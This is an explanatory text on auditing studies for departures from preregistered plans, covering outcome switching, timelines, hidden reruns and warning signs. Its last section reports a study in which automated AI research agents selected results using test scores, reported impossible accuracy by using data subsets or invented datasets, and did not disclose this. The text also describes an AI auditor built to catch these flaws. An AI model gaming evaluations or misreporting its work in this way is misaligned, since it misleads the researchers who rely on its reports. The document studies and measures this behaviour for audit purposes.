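Medical researchers have often compared trials' planned outcomes with the reported ones. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, cite a review of 27 such studies, the largest of which covered 198 trials. They checked by hand all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. For each trial, a researcher listed the outcomes in the last plan dated before the trial began, searched the paper and its appendices for each one, and noted any new outcomes. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the extraction. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. If a paper declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

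They found 756 undeclared discrepancies:

| | Planned | Missing from the paper | Moved between primary and secondary | New and undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 19 | 4 | |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 367 | 1 | |
| All outcomes | 915 | 386 | 5 | 365 |

In all, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one discrepancy. The papers identified only 13.7% of their new outcomes as new.

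Matching reported outcomes to planned ones takes some knowledge of the subject, because outcomes with similar names may differ. In one hepatitis C trial, the researchers had planned to measure the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The paper gave measurements from the fourth week of the 12-week treatment, and the journal's editors mistook these for the planned outcome. In a language-model study, the plan might define "deception rate" as a share of all non-empty answers, while the paper uses the same name for a share of only the answers that the grader could classify.

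The reviewer also has to establish which plan applies. One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, spread over two registries and a protocol. A team with several plans can pick whichever set best fits the paper, so the reviewer should ask it to justify the choice with a reason that doesn't depend on the results.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two of the five journals rejected every letter. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed the replies from 20 trial teams and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some teams said that a missing outcome would appear in a later paper, or cited a protocol that outsiders couldn't read. Others said that they had not meant to manipulate the findings, or that the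 main results were unlikely to change.

One team replied that it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding. Goldacre and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding, because the CONSORT reporting guidelines for trials require authors to declare any change made after a trial starts. But the team's point matters for judging outcome dependence, because researchers who don't know who received which treatment can hardly choose outcomes to fit the difference between the groups. The team still needed to disclose the change, since readers could not otherwise know that it happened or ask when.

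Another team objected that Goldacre and colleagues' counting exaggerated the problem. The team's paper reported depression and anxiety at several time points, and Goldacre and colleagues counted 21 unplanned outcomes, one for each measure and time point that the plan had not specified. The total depends on what counts as one outcome, so a reviewer's report is more useful if it lists the discrepancies instead of leading with a number. Goldacre and colleagues were also judging replies to their own criticism, but they published every coding sheet, and the resulting feedback revealed only two errors among the 756 discrepancies.

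### Automating the comparison

*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The paper presents a tool, also called RegCheck, that uses a language model to speed up the comparison of a plan with a paper. The user uploads both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The tool splits the documents into short passages and finds the ones most similar to the user's definition of each item. The language model then summarises those passages and outputs "yes", "no" or "missing" for whether there is a deviation. The report shows quotations beside each verdict so the user can find them in the original documents. A check takes one to ten minutes and costs about 40 cents.

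In the example shown in RegCheck's *Demo Output Preview*, the researchers had planned to set aside 10% of their data for writing the analysis code and to report results from the other 90%. RegCheck flagged that the quoted parts of the paper mention no such split, and that the plan's statistical models use a transformation that the paper's formulas omit. It gave no verdict on the exclusion criteria because the quoted parts of the plan contained no specific rules.

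A reviewer would want to know about both flagged discrepancies, but the paper may have disclosed one or both of them. One of the quotations from the paper mentions a supplementary table of minor deviations, which the report doesn't include, so the reviewer would have to check that table before raising either discrepancy.

Cummins and colleagues don't report a measured accuracy for RegCheck. They say, based on unsystematic testing, that it often catches deviations their own team had missed, but they warn that it can raise false alarms and miss real deviations. In January 2026 they were still evaluating it and planned to test whether it agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with each other, and whether it finds inconsistencies planted in artificial papers. Until those results exist, a reviewer can use its flags as leads but shouldn't stop looking because it reports "no deviation".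 Reviewers also need permission before they upload a confidential manuscript.

RegCheck compares the contents of two documents. The reviewer needs the log and the study's other records to find out when a team made a change and what the team had seen by then.

### One timeline, then a rerun

The reviewer next opens the authors' log and matches its entries to the departures already found. If the log omits a departure, the reviewer adds it to a list of questions for the authors. The reviewer then puts the study's events in chronological order, using the record that gives the best evidence for each.

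Suppose the log of the honesty experiment had claimed that the team decided to keep the 20 empty answers before seeing any results. The timeline might look like this:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June, 09:00 | The team freezes the plan | Registry |
| 3 June, 10:12 | The first answers arrive | Harness log |
| 3 June, 13:00 | The team decides to keep empty answers | The team's later statement |
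| 3 June, 13:40 | The grader finishes | File of labels |
| 3 June, 13:52 | The registered analysis gives p = 0.14 | Output of the analysis script |
| 3 June, 15:05 | Someone changes the script to keep empty answers | Public repository |
| 4 June, 09:30 | The team writes the log entry | Deviation log |

The earliest record of the change was made more than an hour after the registered result. The team's statement could still be true, because people do make decisions over lunch and write them down the next day. But only the team's memory places the decision before the result, so the reviewer should treat the change as a possible response to p = 0.14 unless another record supports the earlier time. Kaya and colleagues had such a record for one late entry in their database study.

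Even if it were true, the statement "before seeing any results" might mean only that nobody had run the test. By 13:00, answers had been arriving for almost three hours, and anyone watching the harness could have noticed that all the empty ones were in the arm with the honesty request. The reviewer should date first exposure from when someone could have seen relevant outputs, unless access records or a separate file of arm assignments rule that out.

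Even a timeline built from a hash chain will miss any decision that nobody logged.

The reviewer starts the rerun by reproducing the published number from the saved outputs. If that fails, the files or code may not be the ones used for the paper, and there is little point in continuing until the authors explain. The reviewer then writes the registered analysis from the plan, preferably without copying the authors' script, which may contain the same departure. Bronder's study used separate copies of a language model for independent audits like this. If the two analyses disagree, comparing the tasks each one includes shows the cause. In the tampering experiment, they would disagree because of the three refusals.

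Applying each departure separately to the registered analysis then shows how far it moves the estimate and in which direction.

### Calls that the paper doesn't mention

These checks don't help if the team ran the experiment several times and saved only one set of outputs. The company that hosts the model usually has a record of the requests, because it charges for them.

The tampering experiment gives the model each of 400 tasks twice, so the paper reports 800 calls. Suppose the host's records show that it billed the team for 3,200. The 2,400 extra calls could have many innocent explanations, such as a pilot, answers lost to a failing connection, or another project sharing the account. But the team may also have run the whole experiment four times and published the run it liked best. Four independent runs would raise the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to 18.5%.

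The total can't distinguish these explanations, so the reviewer asks for the request log and sorts the calls:

| Calls | What the request log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Registered prompts, with answers in the released data | The reported run |
| 300 | Early versions of the prompts, before the freeze | Pilot |
| 100 | Registered prompts, with the connection lost before the answer arrived | Failed calls that the harness repeated |
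| 400 | Prompts about an unrelated subject | Another project |
| 1,600 | Registered prompts for all 400 tasks in both arms, twice, after the freeze | Two complete runs that the paper omits |

The pilot should appear in the plan's history, and the failed calls in the harness log. The authors need to explain the remaining 1,600 calls. Perhaps a bug corrupted two runs and they discarded them before reading any answers. They should have logged that decision, but it could not have favoured the hypothesis. If they read all three runs and chose one, the false-positive risk was 14.3%.

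If the published run came last, the team may have kept repeating the experiment until it got a significant result. If it came first, the later runs may have been attempts to repeat the finding, and leaving them out would matter most if they failed. The outputs are the best evidence because the reviewer can use them to calculate the result of each run. If the team has deleted them, the request log may still show that the calls took place.

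Matching totals would not prove that the team reported everything, because the team could have used a second account that does not appear on the first account's bill. A team that runs a model on its own hardware may have no bill, but records of computing time can serve a similar purpose. Some hosts bill by the amount of text rather than by the call, so the reviewer has to estimate the number of calls from their typical length. An invoice directly from the host is better evidence than a spreadsheet the team prepared.

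### Warning signs

A reason applied inconsistently is among the most useful warning signs. If a team excludes answers that hit the token limit because they are incomplete, the same reason applies in both arms. Excluding them from only one arm suggests that something besides the stated reason guided the choice, although a coding mistake could have the same effect. The reviewer can apply the exclusion to both arms and check whether the result holds.

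Other signs are weaker. An empty deviation log is suspicious in a long, complicated study, because few of the studies that Claesen and colleagues checked had followed their plans completely. But a short study may have gone to plan, and a vague plan can make deviations impossible to identify. A log whose entries all date from the week of submission was probably reconstructed from memory, so its statements about exposure are less reliable, though not necessarily false. A p-value that drops just below 0.05 after a change deserves a closer look, but some honest changes will have that effect by chance.

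The direction of the changes can also be informative. Suppose a team made ten choices after seeing results, and nine of them moved the estimate towards the hypothesis. If each choice were equally likely to move it either way, like the toss of a fair coin, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of directions. Ten of those have exactly nine moves towards the hypothesis, and one has ten. The chance of at least nine is therefore

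(10 + 1) / 1,024 = 1.1%

This is strong evidence of steering only if the ten choices are independent, as the calculation assumes. Suppose five of the nine favourable choices are one decision applied five times, such as counting an empty answer as "not deceptive" in five experiments where a filter caused the same pattern. Treating these five as one choice leaves six, of which five favoured the hypothesis. The chance of at least five out of six is 7/64, or 10.9%, which is not very unusual.

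The calculation also assumes that an honest choice is as likely to weaken the result as to strengthen it, which may not hold for genuine corrections. If an effect is real, a grader that mislabels answers at random in both arms will make the arms look more alike, and repairing the grader will increase the difference. Suppose the hypothesis is true and each honest repair has an 80% chance of moving the estimate towards it. The probability that at least nine out of ten repairs do so is then 37.6%. The reviewer can't assume that the hypothesis is true, since the study set out to test it, but a team that fixed its mistakes can produce the same pattern as one that searched for favourable changes.

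The count also ignores the size of each change. Nine changes of 0.1 percentage points matter less than one change of 5 points in the other direction, and a single choice could account for a team's whole result even if the directions split evenly. The list must also include every choice made after exposure, even those the authors didn't log, or the count will reflect what they chose to disclose. The 1.1% is the probability of the pattern if the directions were random, not the probability that the team was honest. A reviewer who gets a figure like this has good reason to ask for the justification for each choice and to rely more on the registered result.

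### Whether plans and logs help

This checking takes hours, so it matters whether plans and logs make selective reporting less common or easier to find. Some evidence about plans comes from economics, because its main registry lets researchers register a trial without a detailed analysis plan. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

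Brodeur and colleagues looked for an excess of results that were only just significant. If researchers push borderline results to significance at the 0.05 level, or journals prefer results that reach it, more z-statistics will fall just above 1.96 than just below. Among z-statistics between 1.46 and 2.46, the share above 1.96 was about 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

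Among the preregistered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. Four of the five versions of this comparison were statistically significant. The method of Andrews and Kasy, which estimates how much journals favour significant results, gave a similar result. A significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one in trials with an analysis plan, and 2.09 times as likely in preregistered trials without one.

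This fits the idea that registration constrains researchers only when the plan is detailed, but there are several reasons for caution. Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered the comparison of analysis plans and describe it as exploratory. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The difference also disappeared at the 10% significance threshold. Finally, Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between trials that had analysis plans and unregistered trials, which does not fit well with the view that plans reduce p-hacking. Perhaps the trials registered without a plan were unusual.

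The study's definition of preregistration was also loose. It included any trial registered before the trial ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began. About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles were for outcomes that the registration didn't describe. Economics has no norm of disclosing such departures, so the study can't show whether a deviation log would have helped.

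*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides evidence about logs from two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to plan experiments, run them and write the papers. The study examined whether such systems use test results to choose what to report, which a fair procedure would not do.

Researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Over 200 trials per system, Agent Laboratory selected the top-ranked candidate in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 went from 82% to 31.5%, and it selected the bottom-ranked candidate in 49% of trials after the reversal, up from none. Both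 systems were therefore selecting partly on test results.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes used a subset of the data or invented a new dataset, and the papers it generated did not always disclose this.

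Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect such problems. The auditor was another language model with written rules for recognising each one. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. For flaws that were rare or absent in the systems' own work, they inserted examples by hand. The auditor judged every project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the code and the system's logs.

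| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four flaws | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected, all four flaws | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged, all four flaws | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy, selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Flawed projects detected, selective reporting | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged, selective reporting | 25.0% | 27.0% |

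Half the projects were flawed, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers alone. With the logs and code, it detected more than twice as many cases of selective reporting, but it still missed a third of them and flagged about as many sound projects as before. Where selective reporting is less common, a smaller share of its flags would be right. If 100 out of 1,000 projects were affected, the auditor would correctly flag 67 and wrongly flag 243, so only about one flag in five would be right.

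These results support asking for run logs and code, at least when software did the research. They are much weaker evidence about deviation logs that people keep, because the systems automatically recorded their steps, including runs they later left out of the paper, while a person has to notice a deviation and decide to write it down. The figures also cover logs and code together, so the effect of the logs alone is unclear. A direct test would use studies whose undisclosed choices are already known. One group of reviewers would get the plan and the paper, another would also get the deviation log, and the test would compare how many of those choices each group found.
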